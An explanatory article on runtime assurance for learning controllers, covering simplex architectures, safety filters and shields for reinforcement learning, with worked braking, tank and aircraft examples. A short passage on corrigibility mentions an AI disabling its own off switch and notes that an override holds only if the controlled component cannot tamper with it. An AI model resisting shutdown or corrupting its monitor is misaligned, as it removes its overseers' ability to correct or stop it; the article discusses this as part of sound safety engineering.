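# Runtime Assurance for Learning Systems: the Simplex Architecture, Shielded Reinforcement Learning and Corrigibility

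## Why put a simple controller or a filter over a learning system?

Runtime assurance is a set of methods for keeping a machine safe while it is controlled by a component that nobody has been able to verify. A second mechanism, simple enough for engineers to verify, monitors the machine and overrides the untrusted component when safety is at stake. The methods date from the 1990s, when engineers wanted to test new control software on working plants without risking an accident. Much of the current work applies them to neural networks that learn to drive, fly or steer. The two main forms are the simplex architecture, in which a simple fallback controller takes over the whole machine, and the shield, one kind of safety filter, which leaves the learning component in command but blocks or replaces individual actions.

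Lui Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* illustrates the idea with a programmer who has two programs for sorting a list. Bubble sort is slow but simple enough to prove correct, while ComplexFastSort is fast but too complicated for a proof. The programmer needs correct results, and speed is only desirable. Sha proposes running ComplexFastSort anyway, with a safeguard against its errors.

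The fast program can change the list only through a small verified object named "permute", which lets it move items but not alter, add or delete them. When the program finishes, permute goes through the list once to check that the items are in order. A timer runs for as long as the fast program should need. If a correct answer arrives in time, it becomes the output. Otherwise, bubble sort sorts the list.

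The output is therefore correct whatever the fast sorter does. The proof doesn't depend on how the sorter works, so the sorter can be a program full of bugs or, as Sha points out, a human being. The running time is also bounded, since the worst case is a wasted wait followed by a bubble sort. Sha also gives a medical example in which the untrusted component is a human. After major surgery, a patient can press a button on an infusion pump for more morphine, which can kill in excess. The pump has to be safe even though nobody can verify the patient.

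### Why one simple backup and not three good copies

Running several copies of a program and taking a majority vote, the more familiar way to make software dependable, did not help the factories that Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) had in mind. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, their early report on simplex from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, explains that identical copies share the same design errors and that voting makes upgrades nearly impossible. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old majority outvotes them, and if they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails. The report also describes a factory that never installed a proven process improvement because the last attempt to edit the control code had brought the line down and the line manager did not want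 another.

*Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of course slides based on Sha's own, turns the case for a simple backup into arithmetic. The slides postulate that the probability of a component running for a time $t$ without failure is

$$R(t) = e^{-kCt/E}$$

where $C$ is the component's complexity, $E$ the effort spent on getting it right, and $k$ a constant. Take a component that fails on average once in ten years. It has a 90% chance of surviving the first year. Three such components with a majority vote do better, at 97%, but only if each of them gets the full budget. Split one budget three ways and the figure drops to 83%, worse than the single component. After fifteen years the single component is down to 22% and the three full-budget copies to 13%, because by then most of the copies have probably failed. Now put beside the single component a backup with a tenth of its complexity,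 and the chance that at least one of the two still works after fifteen years is 89%.

That last number is optimistic because it gives the backup a full budget of its own, treats the two failures as independent, and assumes that the switching logic never errs. The formula itself is postulated, not measured. Still, the direction of the result does not depend on the exact numbers, because a backup that only has to keep the system safe can be much simpler than one that has to do the whole job. The slides give the example of power steering. The motor makes steering easy, but a plain mechanical linkage is enough to let the driver keep control of the wheels when the power fails.

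### The control loop, and what learning does to it

Sorting is a favorable example because checking that a list is sorted is far easier than sorting it. Commands to a moving machine are harder to check than a sorted list.

A control loop controls a physical system, called the plant, such as a car, a drone or a chemical reactor. Sensors measure the plant's state, meaning the quantities that affect what happens next, such as position and speed. A controller is a rule that chooses an action based on the state, and actuators carry the action out. The action and small disturbances from the surroundings change the state, and the loop repeats. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, uses a simple example in which a dot moves along a line towards a wall 50 metres away. The dot should get close to the wall quickly but must not hit it. The ambitious controller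 always commands full speed, one metre per second, and the fallback controller always commands a stop.

Sha's method judges a command by the state it would lead to, and rejects the command if the simple controller could no longer keep the system safe from there. It uses this test because nobody can check the command "full speed" for correctness directly, the way permute can check whether a list is in order. At full speed $v$ and maximum braking rate $a$, Crenshaw's dot needs $v^2/2a$, or 3.5 metres, to stop. A dot moving at full speed 47 metres along the line has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop in time. The states from which the simple controller can still keep the system safe form the recoverable region, and simplex has to switch to that controller before the system leaves the region.

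If the ambitious controller were as simple as Crenshaw's, an engineer could verify it directly and would not need a simple controller or filter over it. Verification means showing that a system meets its stated requirements, and this is hard to do for learned controllers. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) acknowledge notable efforts to build provably safe neural controllers, but find that the complexity and continual change of these systems often prevent a rigorous guarantee. The problem remains with larger models. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) describe severe difficulties of scale and specification with the large language and vision models that engineers now build into vehicles and robots. Specification is difficult because a requirement such as "keep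 clear of pedestrians" is about objects and distances, while the network's input is an array of pixels. To prove that the network meets the requirement, someone would first have to define mathematically which arrays contain a pedestrian.

Testing does not fill the gap either, at least where the standard is high. Commercial aviation defines an "extremely improbable" failure as one in a billion flight hours, according to Hobbs and colleagues. A single aircraft would have to fly for about 114,000 years to log that many hours, and if the network were then retrained, the evidence might no longer apply.

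Runtime assurance lets engineers verify the fallback controller and the mechanism that decides when to override, instead of the learning component. Neither proof gets harder when the learning component gets bigger, and engineers don't have to redo either one when they retrain it. Zheng and colleagues describe this as separating capability from authority: the learned component can be as capable as its makers like, but its power over the machine is conditional. Hobbs and colleagues caution that engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller, because runtime assurance is meant to add to confidence in a system. If the fallback controller has to step in too often, the system may be safe but of little use, like a car that is constantly braking.

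In either form, the mechanism sits between the action the learning component proposes and the action the machine executes. *RTAEval* (2023), a framework for evaluating such mechanisms, sorts them into switches, which pick one of two controllers according to the current state, and filters, which blend the outputs of both. The general aim, according to Hobbs and colleagues, is to change the proposed action only as much as needed to keep the system within its safety constraints.

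### Reinforcement learning

Most work on shields concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program (the "agent") learns by trial and error. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and a reward, which is a number the agent receives after each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and learning is the search for a policy with a high expected reward. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a delivery drone on a grid of cells. From one cell, the action "north" takes the drone north with probability $p$, and with probability $1-p$ the wind carries it diagonally into a building. The agent can discover this only through exploration, which means trying actions whose consequences it cannot yet predict,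 and some of those actions crash the drone. A designer can attach a penalty to crashes, but the agent has to crash to learn from the penalty, and even a fully trained policy is not guaranteed to avoid unsafe actions. A shield stops an unsafe action before the drone carries it out. Engineers compute the shield in advance from a model of the environment and a statement of what must not happen.

### What an override can promise

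Preventing specific bad outcomes is a narrower goal than getting everything one might want from a system. Computer scientists distinguish safety properties from liveness properties. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, for example that a drone never collides with a building. If the drone does collide with one, a recording up to that moment proves the violation. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that the drone reaches its destination. No finite recording can prove a violation of this property, because the drone might still arrive after the recording ends.

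The distinction matters here because overriding is well suited to safety. A mechanism that blocks bad actions can keep a drone from hitting walls, but a drone that never takes off also meets that requirement. To ensure that the drone arrives, the mechanism would also have to force actions, and Koenighofer and colleagues point out that any such intervention may come too early, since the agent might have got there unaided. As a partial remedy, they note that a shield can stop the drone from draining its battery before arrival, and that under some assumptions about how the agent explores, keeping the destination within reach is enough to ensure arrival.

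Adding a deadline turns a requirement that something eventually happen into a safety property. "The drone arrives within 30 minutes" is a safety property because after 30 minutes everyone can see whether it has failed. Sha's timer likewise replaces "the sorting program will finish eventually," which no monitor could ever catch the program violating, with "it finishes by the time the timer runs out," which a monitor can act on.

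### Where the ideas come from

The oldest related approach is supervisory control theory, which Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed in the 1980s for discrete-event systems. These systems jump from one state to another as events occur, like a production line on which machines start, finish and break down. A supervisor watches the events and can disable some of them, such as a machine starting. Because it cannot disable breakdowns, it has to prevent any start after which a breakdown would lead to a state the system must avoid. Koenighofer and colleagues note that shields fit this framework, with the shield as the supervisor and the learning agent as the lower-level controller.

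Simplex was developed separately, by people working on real-time software. The 1995 report by Sha and colleagues presents it as a way to upgrade hardware and software on a running system despite errors in the new modules, and does not involve machine learning. Sha's 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" gave the principle its slogan. *RTAEval* credits simplex with the first recognisably modern version of runtime assurance. The untrusted component has changed since then. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces the applications from new controllers and online updates, through security, to deep learning and reinforcement learning.

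Roderick Bloem, Bettina Könighofer and others introduced shields later, in 2015, for reactive systems, which are programs that respond continuously to inputs. Again, no learning was involved. According to a survey by Könighofer and colleagues, the first shields for reinforcement learning appeared in a 2017 journal article, and the first body of work on them dates to 2018. Also in 2018, Nathan Fulton and André Platzer published a related method built on a theorem prover.

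In 2015 Nate Soares and others also published *Corrigibility*, a paper from a very different community, one concerned with AI systems capable enough to resist the people in charge of them. An AI system is corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction and shutdown by its operators and does not work against them. A system that disabled its own off switch to finish a task would not be corrigible.

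Corrigibility and runtime assurance both concern a capable component that others must be able to override. The argument for calling a system with a switch or a shield corrigible by construction is that the override works whatever the component does, but this holds only if the component cannot tamper with the override. Sha's proof for his sorting system, for example, is the same whether a human sorter is glad of the backup or would like to unplug it. The proof does require that the untrusted sorter cannot corrupt the checker or the bubble sort, which is why Sha puts the two sorting programs in separate virtual machines.

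## How does the simplex architecture decide when to switch?

A simplex architecture has three parts: the learning component, a verified fallback controller, and a verified decision module that puts one of the two controllers in command. The decision module works in fixed periods, often a fraction of a second long, and every period follows the same steps:

1. Sensors take readings, and software estimates the plant's state from them.
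2. The learning component proposes an action.
3. The decision module works out every state the plant could be in at the next check if the action goes ahead.
4. If the fallback controller could keep the plant safe from all of those states, the proposed action goes to the actuators. If not, the fallback controller takes command.
5. The plant moves, and the next period begins.

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) splits the test in step 4 into two conditions. Every state the plant can reach during the period must be safe, and every state it can reach at the end of the period must be recoverable. Without the first condition, a drone could pass the test and still hit a mast before the next check.

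### The recoverable region and the proof

Crenshaw's dot was 47 metres along its line and moving at full speed. It had not hit anything yet, but it was already outside the recoverable region, which has an exact definition.

Let $C$ be the set of states that satisfy the safety rules, and let $\phi(t;x)$ be the state the plant reaches after time $t$ if it starts in state $x$ with the fallback controller in command throughout. The recoverable region is

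$$R = \{\,x : \phi(t;x) \in C \ \text{ for all } t \ge 0\,\}.$$

If the plant is subject to disturbances, the condition has to hold for every possible disturbance. The region $R$ depends on the fallback controller, so it is smaller for a car whose fallback only brakes gently than for one whose fallback brakes hard. Once the plant is in $R$, the fallback controller also keeps it there, because the rest of a safe trajectory is also safe.

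The safety proof is an induction over the checks. Suppose the plant starts in $R$. If the decision module accepts the proposed action at a check, the plant stays safe during the period and ends it in $R$, because the test requires both. If the decision module rejects the action, the fallback controller takes over from a state in $R$ and so keeps the plant safe and in $R$. Either way, the plant is in $R$ at the next check, and the argument repeats.

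Like Sha's proof for the sorting programs, this one holds whatever the untrusted component does. But it relies on an accurate model of the plant, sound sensors, a decision module that the learning component cannot corrupt, and every check finishing in time.

### What delay costs

The timing of the switch matters even when every part works. For example, a car is driving toward a wall at 20 m/s. It can brake at 5 m/s² and accelerate at 2 m/s², and the decision module checks it every 0.1 seconds. The fallback controller brakes as hard as it can.

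From 20 m/s the car needs $20^2/(2\cdot 5) = 40$ metres to stop. A decision module that switched at 40 metres would be too late, because the car keeps moving until the next check. In the worst case the learning component accelerates for the whole 0.1 seconds between checks, so the car covers 2.01 metres and reaches 20.2 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes $20.2^2/10 = 40.8$ metres, so the fallback controller has to take over if the wall is less than $2.01 + 40.8 = 42.8$ metres away. If the checks were 0.5 seconds apart, the car could cover 10.25 metres and reach 21 m/s between them, and the threshold would rise to 54.35 metres.

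For speed $v$, acceleration $a$, braking rate $b$ and period $T$, the threshold is

$$vT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 + \frac{(v+aT)^2}{2b} \;=\; \frac{v^2}{2b} + \Bigl(1+\frac{a}{b}\Bigr)\Bigl(vT+\tfrac{1}{2}aT^2\Bigr).$$

The first term on the right is the stopping distance without delay, and the second is the extra margin needed because of the delay. In this example, each metre the car can travel before the next check adds 1.4 metres to the required margin, 1 metre for the travel itself and 0.4 metres for the extra braking needed because the car has sped up.

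Including the delay in the switching threshold reduces performance because the car must brake earlier. Between 42.8 and 54.35 metres from the wall, a system that checks every 0.5 seconds brakes, while one that checks every 0.1 seconds would let the learning component drive. Leaving the delay out makes the system unsafe. Suppose the threshold is 40 metres and the check finds the car at 40.1. The module lets the car accelerate, and even if the fallback controller takes over 0.1 seconds later, the car hits the wall at about 5 m/s. With a 0.5-second period, it hits at about 12 m/s, or 43 km/h.

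The period $T$ in the formula has to cover sensing and switching delays as well as the interval between checks. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists enough lead time for these delays among the requirements for safe switching. If old sensor readings and slow brakes add 0.4 seconds, the car with the 0.1-second check needs the same 54.35 metres as the car that checks less often. A decision module can require slightly less distance if it checks the proposed action instead of assuming the worst. If the learning component proposes to hold the car's speed for 0.1 seconds, 42 metres is enough.

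The same calculation works for quantities other than distance. Phan and colleagues apply it to the battery of a small rover that has no map and can only be sure of reaching a charging station by retracing its route. Their decision module sends the rover back unless the battery has enough charge for one more period of travel at maximum power, a half-turn, the same stretch in reverse, and the recorded route back to the last station. In one simulation, the rover turned back with 29.07 units of charge out of 100 and reached the station with 0.07 left. The researchers assumed perfect motion and position estimates and set the rule's term for such errors to zero, but a real rover would need a nonzero value.

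### Finding the region

One formula describes the car's recoverable region, but few plants are so simple. Engineers have two main ways to compute a region for the others.

A Lyapunov function $V(x)$ assigns each state a number that behaves like energy. It is zero at the point where the fallback controller brings the plant to rest, positive everywhere else, and always falling while the fallback controller is in command. If $V$ starts at or below some level $c$, it can therefore never rise above $c$. The states with $V(x) \le c$ form a region that the plant cannot leave, and the engineer picks the largest $c$ for which the whole region respects the safety limits and the power of the actuators. When the plant under its fallback controller is linear, $\dot{x} = Ax$, a quadratic function works, and the region is an ellipsoid:

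$$\{\,x : x^\top P x \le c\,\}, \qquad A^\top P + PA = -Q,$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are positive definite matrices. The engineer chooses $Q$ and solves for $P$.

Hobbs and colleagues give an example in which the fallback controller pulls a weight back to the centre like a damped spring. Position $x_1$ and velocity $x_2$ must both stay between −1 and 1. They use $V = 1.2x_1^2 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 1.1x_2^2$ with $c = 1$. The ellipse $V \le 1$ fits inside the limits, and under the fallback controller $V$ changes at the rate $-0.2x_1^2 - 2x_2^2$, which is negative everywhere except at rest in the centre. The decision module only has to evaluate one short expression at run time.

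The ellipsoid test is conservative, so it rejects some recoverable states. A weight at rest at position 0.95 has $V = 1.08$, so the decision module would treat it as unrecoverable, although the spring would pull it back. An ellipsoid has a fixed, symmetrical shape, and the true recoverable region of a nonlinear plant may look quite different.

Reachability analysis computes the plant's possible paths directly. When done offline, it divides the state space into cells, calculates where the fallback controller would take the plant from each cell, and stores the cells from which every path is safe. This method can represent irregularly shaped safe regions, but the number of cells multiplies with each added state variable.

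A real-time analysis covers only the current state. The decision module simulates the fallback controller from the predicted next state for a limited time. It checks that the path obeys the rules and ends in a small set of states already known to be safe forever. Such states are often easy to name, such as a car at a standstill, an aeroplane circling in clear air, or a spacecraft in a safe orbit. Hobbs and colleagues note that this approach also works better in a changing environment, since nobody has to recompute a whole region when an obstacle moves.

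When there are disturbances or the sensors are uncertain, the decision module has to compute a tube of states that contains every possible path, instead of simulating a single path. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, describe how the software encloses the reachable states at each step in a shape it can handle. The shape includes some states the plant can't reach, and this excess builds up from step to step. The decision module may then switch because the tube includes an unsafe state that the plant can't reach. The computation may also miss its deadline, which in an ordinary simplex architecture leaves the decision module without a result.

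### Handing command back

After a switch, the fallback controller needs a rule for returning command to the learning component. Hobbs and colleagues call a system unlatched if it returns command as soon as the plant is back in the safe set, and latched if it waits for a separate release condition. The safety proof covers both, as long as every action from the learning component passes the usual test, but the two can behave very differently.

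Suppose a check finds the car 42.7 metres from the wall, just below its threshold. After 0.2 seconds of braking, it is 38.8 metres away and moving at 19 m/s. The threshold for that speed is slightly below 38.8 metres, so an unlatched system returns command to the learning component. If the learning component then accelerates for 0.1 seconds, it uses up nearly all the remaining margin, and the fallback controller has to brake almost to a standstill, about 3 centimetres from the wall. The car never breaks a safety rule, but passengers would find the ride unacceptable.

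When the plant stays near the edge of the region, small fluctuations in the readings can also flip the decision back and forth at every check. This chattering causes jerky motion and wears out actuators. The usual remedy is hysteresis, a stricter condition for returning command to the learning component than for letting it keep command. If the car in the example had to be 20% beyond its threshold before the learning component could drive again, the fallback controller would keep braking until the car slowed to about 8 m/s. With a Lyapunov function, the rule can be to return command only when $V(x) \le \alpha c$ for some $\alpha$ below 1. Either way, the machine spends longer under its less capable controller.

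### Changing the command instead of the controller

A switch intervenes abruptly. The car drives freely until 42.8 metres and then brakes with full force. A safety filter can intervene more gently. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) compares the two methods. Its simplex filter executes the proposed action if the predicted state lies in the safe set, and otherwise executes the backup controller's action. Its other filter looks for the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies a set of constraints.

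Those constraints usually come from a control barrier function $h(x)$, which is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. In a common form, the filter solves

$$\min_u \; \|u - u_{\text{proposed}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\gamma\, h(x).$$

The constraint limits how fast the plant may approach the boundary. This limit tightens as the plant gets closer, and at the boundary $h$ must not decrease.

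For the car, $h = d - v^2/10$ is the distance that would be left if it braked now. If the filter works continuously, the constraint becomes a cap on acceleration, $u \le 5(\gamma h/v - 1)$. With $\gamma = 1$ per second and the car doing 20 m/s, the cap at 68 metres from the wall is 2 m/s², so the filter changes nothing. At 60 metres the car may hold its speed but not accelerate, at 50 metres it has to brake at half force, and at 40 metres at full force. A larger $\gamma$ makes the filter intervene later and more abruptly. With $\gamma = 10$, it first intervenes at 42.8 metres, almost exactly where the simplex architecture with a 0.1-second check would switch.

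The two methods are related. In *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) find that seemingly unrelated kinds of filter share a modular structure. *Physical AI* summarises that structure as a monitor that evaluates proposed commands and an intervention that replaces the unsafe ones. According to *Safety with Agency* (2025), a paper on driver assistance in motor racing, the analysis covers reachability methods, barrier functions, predictive control and Lyapunov methods. On this view, a simplex architecture is a filter whose only intervention is to switch to the fallback controller.

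Filters behave more smoothly but have their own problems. Jäger and colleagues point out that the optimisation can have no solution when constraints conflict or actuators reach their limits, and that for some plants its running time is hard to bound. Filters can also chatter as the constraint toggles on and off near the boundary. *Physical AI* therefore calls for a fallback in case the optimisation fails, which brings back part of the simplex architecture. Blending the outputs of two controllers can also fail, because the outputs can cancel. For example, if one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, the average of the two steers into the tree.

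### Black-box simplex: checking the plan, not the controller

A simplex architecture needs a fallback controller that has been proven safe. For a linear plant with linear limits, a standard calculation can produce both the controller and the switching rule. No standard calculation exists for nonlinear plants, and some of the best candidates for the fallback controller, such as neural networks or controllers that solve an optimisation problem at every step, are as hard to verify as the learning component. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for this proof. Its decision module checks each plan that the fallback controller produces and always keeps one checked plan in reserve.

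In each period, the learning component proposes a single command. The fallback controller takes it as the first command of a plan and adds its own commands to bring the plant to safety. The decision module checks the whole plan against a model of the plant. The new plan replaces the stored one only if it passes this check in time. The decision module then executes the first command of the stored plan and removes it from the plan, or repeats it if it is the only one left.

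To pass, a plan must be permanently safe, meaning that the plant stays within its limits, whatever the disturbances, while it executes the plan's commands and then repeats the last one forever. A car's plan could end with the car parked at the side of the road.

By the safety theorem, the system stays safe whatever the learning component and the fallback controller output, provided that it starts with a permanently safe plan and the decision module accepts only permanently safe plans. The proof is again by induction, this time on the stored plan. After the plant executes the first command of a permanently safe plan, the rest of the plan is permanently safe from the new state, and the decision module replaces it only with another permanently safe plan. Having such a plan proves that the current state is recoverable, so nobody has to map the whole recoverable region.

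A decision module that rejected everything would satisfy this theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second one, about transparency. It shows that the plant always executes the learning component's commands if all of those commands are recoverable, the fallback controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the decision module accepts every safe plan. Control also returns to the learning component automatically, as soon as the decision module accepts a new plan. Mehmood and colleagues call this reverse switching, a term from the Neural Simplex Architecture, which retrains the learning component while the system runs.

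#### Robots crossing a circle

The first test simulated robots spread around a circle with a radius of 10 units, each heading for the opposite side. Any two robots had to stay at least 1.7 units apart. Both controllers solved an optimisation problem at each step, and the researchers made unsafe versions by cutting the number of iterations. In a run with seven robots, the fallback controller produced an unsafe plan at step 11. The decision module rejected it, and the stored plan brought all seven to safety. In a harder run with twelve robots, the decision module rejected ten plans. All the robots still reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

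In the researchers' tests with uncertain sensor readings or motion, the check took about 2 milliseconds or less on a laptop for seven robots with 28 state variables in total. Under sensor uncertainty, however, the calculated set of possible positions grew with time because a stored list of commands can't react to events. A verified fallback controller would correct course along the way.

The theorem also depends on the check being correct, and the check for the robots has a gap. A plan passes if the robots keep their distance throughout and finally move off in straight lines that do not cross. But one robot can pass just behind the starting point of a much slower one without their paths crossing, and come closer than 1.7 units. The simulated robots kept their distance, but the check as stated in the paper does not guarantee that they always will.

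#### F-16s on a collision course

The second simulation put F-16 aircraft on a circle, all flying towards the centre at 807 feet per second. An autopilot that sent every aircraft straight across took the place of the learning component. The fallback controller was a set of neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. These networks were poorly suited to the job because they compress a much larger table of decisions and the original design was for two aircraft. The researchers compared the networks alone with the same networks inside the black-box architecture, which had to keep the aircraft 1,500 feet apart.

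| Aircraft | Circle diameter (feet) | Closest approach, networks alone (feet) | Closest approach, black-box simplex (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90,000 | 175 | 1,602 |
| 4 | 70,000 | 5,342 | 1,600 |
| 7 | 70,000 | 277 | no collision |
| 15 | 90,000 | collision | 1,500.5 |

In the four-aircraft run, the architecture also reduced interference. The networks alone kept the aircraft safe but sent them on wide detours, while the black-box version let them fly much closer to their intended lines. In the seven-aircraft case, the researchers changed the required distance to 1,000 and then 500 feet, and the aircraft passed closer together each time without colliding. With the networks alone, this change would have required recomputing the decision table and retraining. With fifteen aircraft, the traffic settled into a pattern like a roundabout that nobody had programmed.

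The aircraft check avoids the robots' gap by requiring the distance between every pair to be growing at the end of the plan. If two aircraft then fly straight at constant speed, the distance keeps growing. Computing time is more of a problem. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time per aircraft on a laptop. At that rate, a single processor would need about 16 seconds to simulate a one-minute plan for fifteen aircraft, but the system makes a decision every two seconds. Simulating the aircraft in parallel would cut the 16 seconds to about one. If the check missed its deadline, the aircraft would stay safe but would fly the stored plan instead of crossing the circle.

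### Several fallbacks, and a region built at run time

Jäger and colleagues try to be less cautious than a fixed region requires, without the computing load of checking everything live. They do the computationally demanding reachability analysis in advance, separately for different operating conditions, and combine the results while the machine runs. In their example, a delivery robot must stay within 1 metre of its path on a pavement. How well a fallback controller can bring it back depends on how sharply the path bends.

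Before the robot runs, the method finds a small ellipsoid of states in which the fallback controller is stable on any permitted bend. It then divides the possible bends into narrow ranges. For each range, it finds the states from which the robot can return to the ellipsoid without straying more than 1 metre from the path. At run time, the decision module estimates which ranges the robot will meet while it recovers, and keeps only the states that are recoverable in all of them. This region is at least as large as one that has to work on every bend, and usually larger. The preparation took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each fallback controller.

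The method also allows several fallback controllers. The learning component may act as long as at least one of them could recover from the predicted next state. If none could, the last one that passed this check takes over, and it can hand over to a faster one during the recovery. The robot had two fallback controllers, a slow one at 1 m/s with a larger recoverable region and a fast one at 1.5 m/s with a smaller region.

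In a simulation that matched the model exactly, the researchers reversed the robot's steering for three seconds in each of 1,000 runs per set-up. The robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from the path. Having both fallback controllers available gave the learning component slightly more freedom. The robot was on average 0.44 metres off the path when the decision module switched, compared with 0.41 for the slow controller alone and 0.39 for the fast one.

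The real robot did not match the model. In the exact simulation, it had been enough for the decision module to look one step (0.05 seconds) ahead, but with the same setting the real robot strayed between 5.4 and 11.4 metres from its path. When the module looked ten steps ahead, the robot stayed within the limit with either fallback controller alone. With both together, it broke the limit in 3 of 43 interventions, by at most 11 centimetres. With fifteen steps, it stayed within 0.69 metres of its path in every set-up.

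Looking further ahead makes the fallback controller take over earlier, as the larger threshold did for the car. But the car's threshold followed from a known delay, whereas Jäger and colleagues found theirs by trying different values until the violations stopped. They propose adding wheel slip and actuator delay to the model so that they can derive the margin from a proof instead. Zheng and colleagues make testing a permanent part of their design and use it to calibrate the simplex layer's thresholds.

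The researchers then used a twelve-step lookahead and a main controller that was a neural network trained to imitate a human driver. In three runs on an urban test track, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path, and the fallback controllers took over about once per run, for roughly a second at most. In the earlier tests on circular tracks, the decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, within a 50-millisecond control period. Jäger and colleagues measured these times but did not prove an upper bound, and they leave a formal timing analysis to future work.

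## How is a shield computed, and what does it guarantee?

A simplex architecture can only be as permissive as its fallback controller, but a shield doesn't need a fallback controller. Instead, an algorithm uses the safety rule and a model of the environment to find the winning region, which is the set of all states from which an agent can avoid every unsafe state whatever the environment does. In the same model, this region contains the recoverable region of every possible fallback controller. The shield allows any action that is certain to keep the system in the winning region and replaces any other action with one that is.

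Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues worked out this construction for reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The learning component opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy. The heater's consumption depends on how full the tank is, but nobody knows exactly how. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and users draw off up to 1 litre per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after every switch the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

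### The rule and the model

Engineers write the safety rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("always") and X ("at the next step") to ordinary logic. With steps of one second, part of the tank's rule reads

$$G\bigl((\text{closed} \wedge X\,\text{open}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{open} \wedge XXX\,\text{open})\bigr).$$

In words, if the valve is closed now and open a second later, it has to stay open for the two seconds after that.

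A standard procedure translates the formula into a safety automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the system's behaviour step by step and moves to an error state as soon as the behaviour breaks the rule. The tank's automaton needs six states to track how long the valve has had its current setting: open for one second, two seconds, or three or more, and the same for closed. It also moves to the error state if the level leaves the range from 1 to 99 litres, which leaves a litre to spare at either end.

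The model of the environment, which Alshiekh and colleagues call an abstraction, is a second automaton. It has 100 states, one for each litre of water, and records which levels can follow which. The level can drop by up to 1 litre per second when the valve is closed and rise by up to 2 when it is open. The abstraction contains no probabilities and nothing about energy. It must be conservative, meaning it includes everything the real tank can do, but it may also include things the real tank never does.

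### Solving the game

The algorithm combines the two automata into a game between the agent and the environment. In each round the environment picks the next observation from those the abstraction allows, and the agent picks an action. The agent loses if the system ever breaks the rule.

The game has 602 states: 600 combinations of six valve states and 100 levels, one error state for all violations, and one "paradise" state. If the environment does something the abstraction rules out, the game moves to paradise and the agent wins. This is reasonable because no strategy can prepare for an environment that departs from its model, but it also means the shield guarantees nothing in that case.

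The algorithm finds the winning region by working backwards from the set of unsafe states. It repeatedly adds every state from which the environment can force the game into the set, whichever action the agent takes, until there are none left to add. Koenighofer and colleagues call the added states "dangerous". The states outside the final set form the winning region. The computation takes time proportional to the size of the game.

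For the tank, the steps backwards look like this. Suppose the valve has been open for two seconds and has to stay open for a third. If the level is above 97 litres, the inflow could push it past 99, so this state is dangerous. A second earlier, with two more seconds to go, every level above 95 is dangerous for the same reason. Another second earlier, the agent is deciding whether to open the valve at all. Opening it commits the tank to three seconds of inflow, and

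$$93 + 3 \times 2 = 99,$$

so the shield blocks "open" at any level above 93 litres. A tank at 94 litres with a closed valve is still in the winning region, because the agent can leave the valve closed.

The lower limit works the same way. If the agent closes the valve with less than 4 litres in the tank, three seconds of outflow could take the level below 1 litre. The shield therefore keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres. It does this even if nobody would have drawn water during those three seconds, because it has to allow for the possibility that someone will.

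Once the algorithm has found the winning region $W$, the rule for the shield's output is short. Let $g$ be the current state of the game, $l$ the observation, $a$ the proposed action, and $\delta(g,l,a)$ the state that follows. Then

$$\text{executed action} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \delta(g,l,a) \in W,\\ a' & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $a'$ is a fixed action with $\delta(g,l,a') \in W$. If the agent supplies a ranked list of actions instead of a single one, the shield executes the first safe action on the list and chooses its own only if the list has none.

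This is a post-shield, which corrects the action after the agent has chosen. A pre-shield uses the same winning region but gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. Koenighofer and colleagues note that a pre-shield is simple to add to learning algorithms that accept a list of forbidden actions, as versions of several common algorithms do. A post-shield works with any algorithm, though careless integration can slow learning.

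### Correctness and minimal interference

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties of the shield. One is correctness, which means that the system never breaks the safety rule and the shield always has at least one action available. The proof is the same induction as for the simplex architecture, with the winning region in place of the recoverable region. By definition, for each state in the winning region and every possible observation, at least one action leads to another state in the region, and the shield executes only such actions. The region contains no state in which the system has broken the rule, unless the environment has already departed from the abstraction.

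Minimal interference means that the shield blocks an action only if it has to. Any action it blocks would lead out of the winning region, and outside that region the environment can force a violation of the rule. Because the rule is a safety property, the violation would come after finitely many steps.

Suppose a second environment picks at random among all the moves the abstraction allows. The agent could not tell this environment from the real one by what it has observed so far. Whatever the agent does after the blocked action, there is a nonzero probability that this environment makes exactly the moves of the winning strategy. A shield that allowed the action would fail in this environment, so every shield that is correct for all environments fitting the abstraction must also block it.

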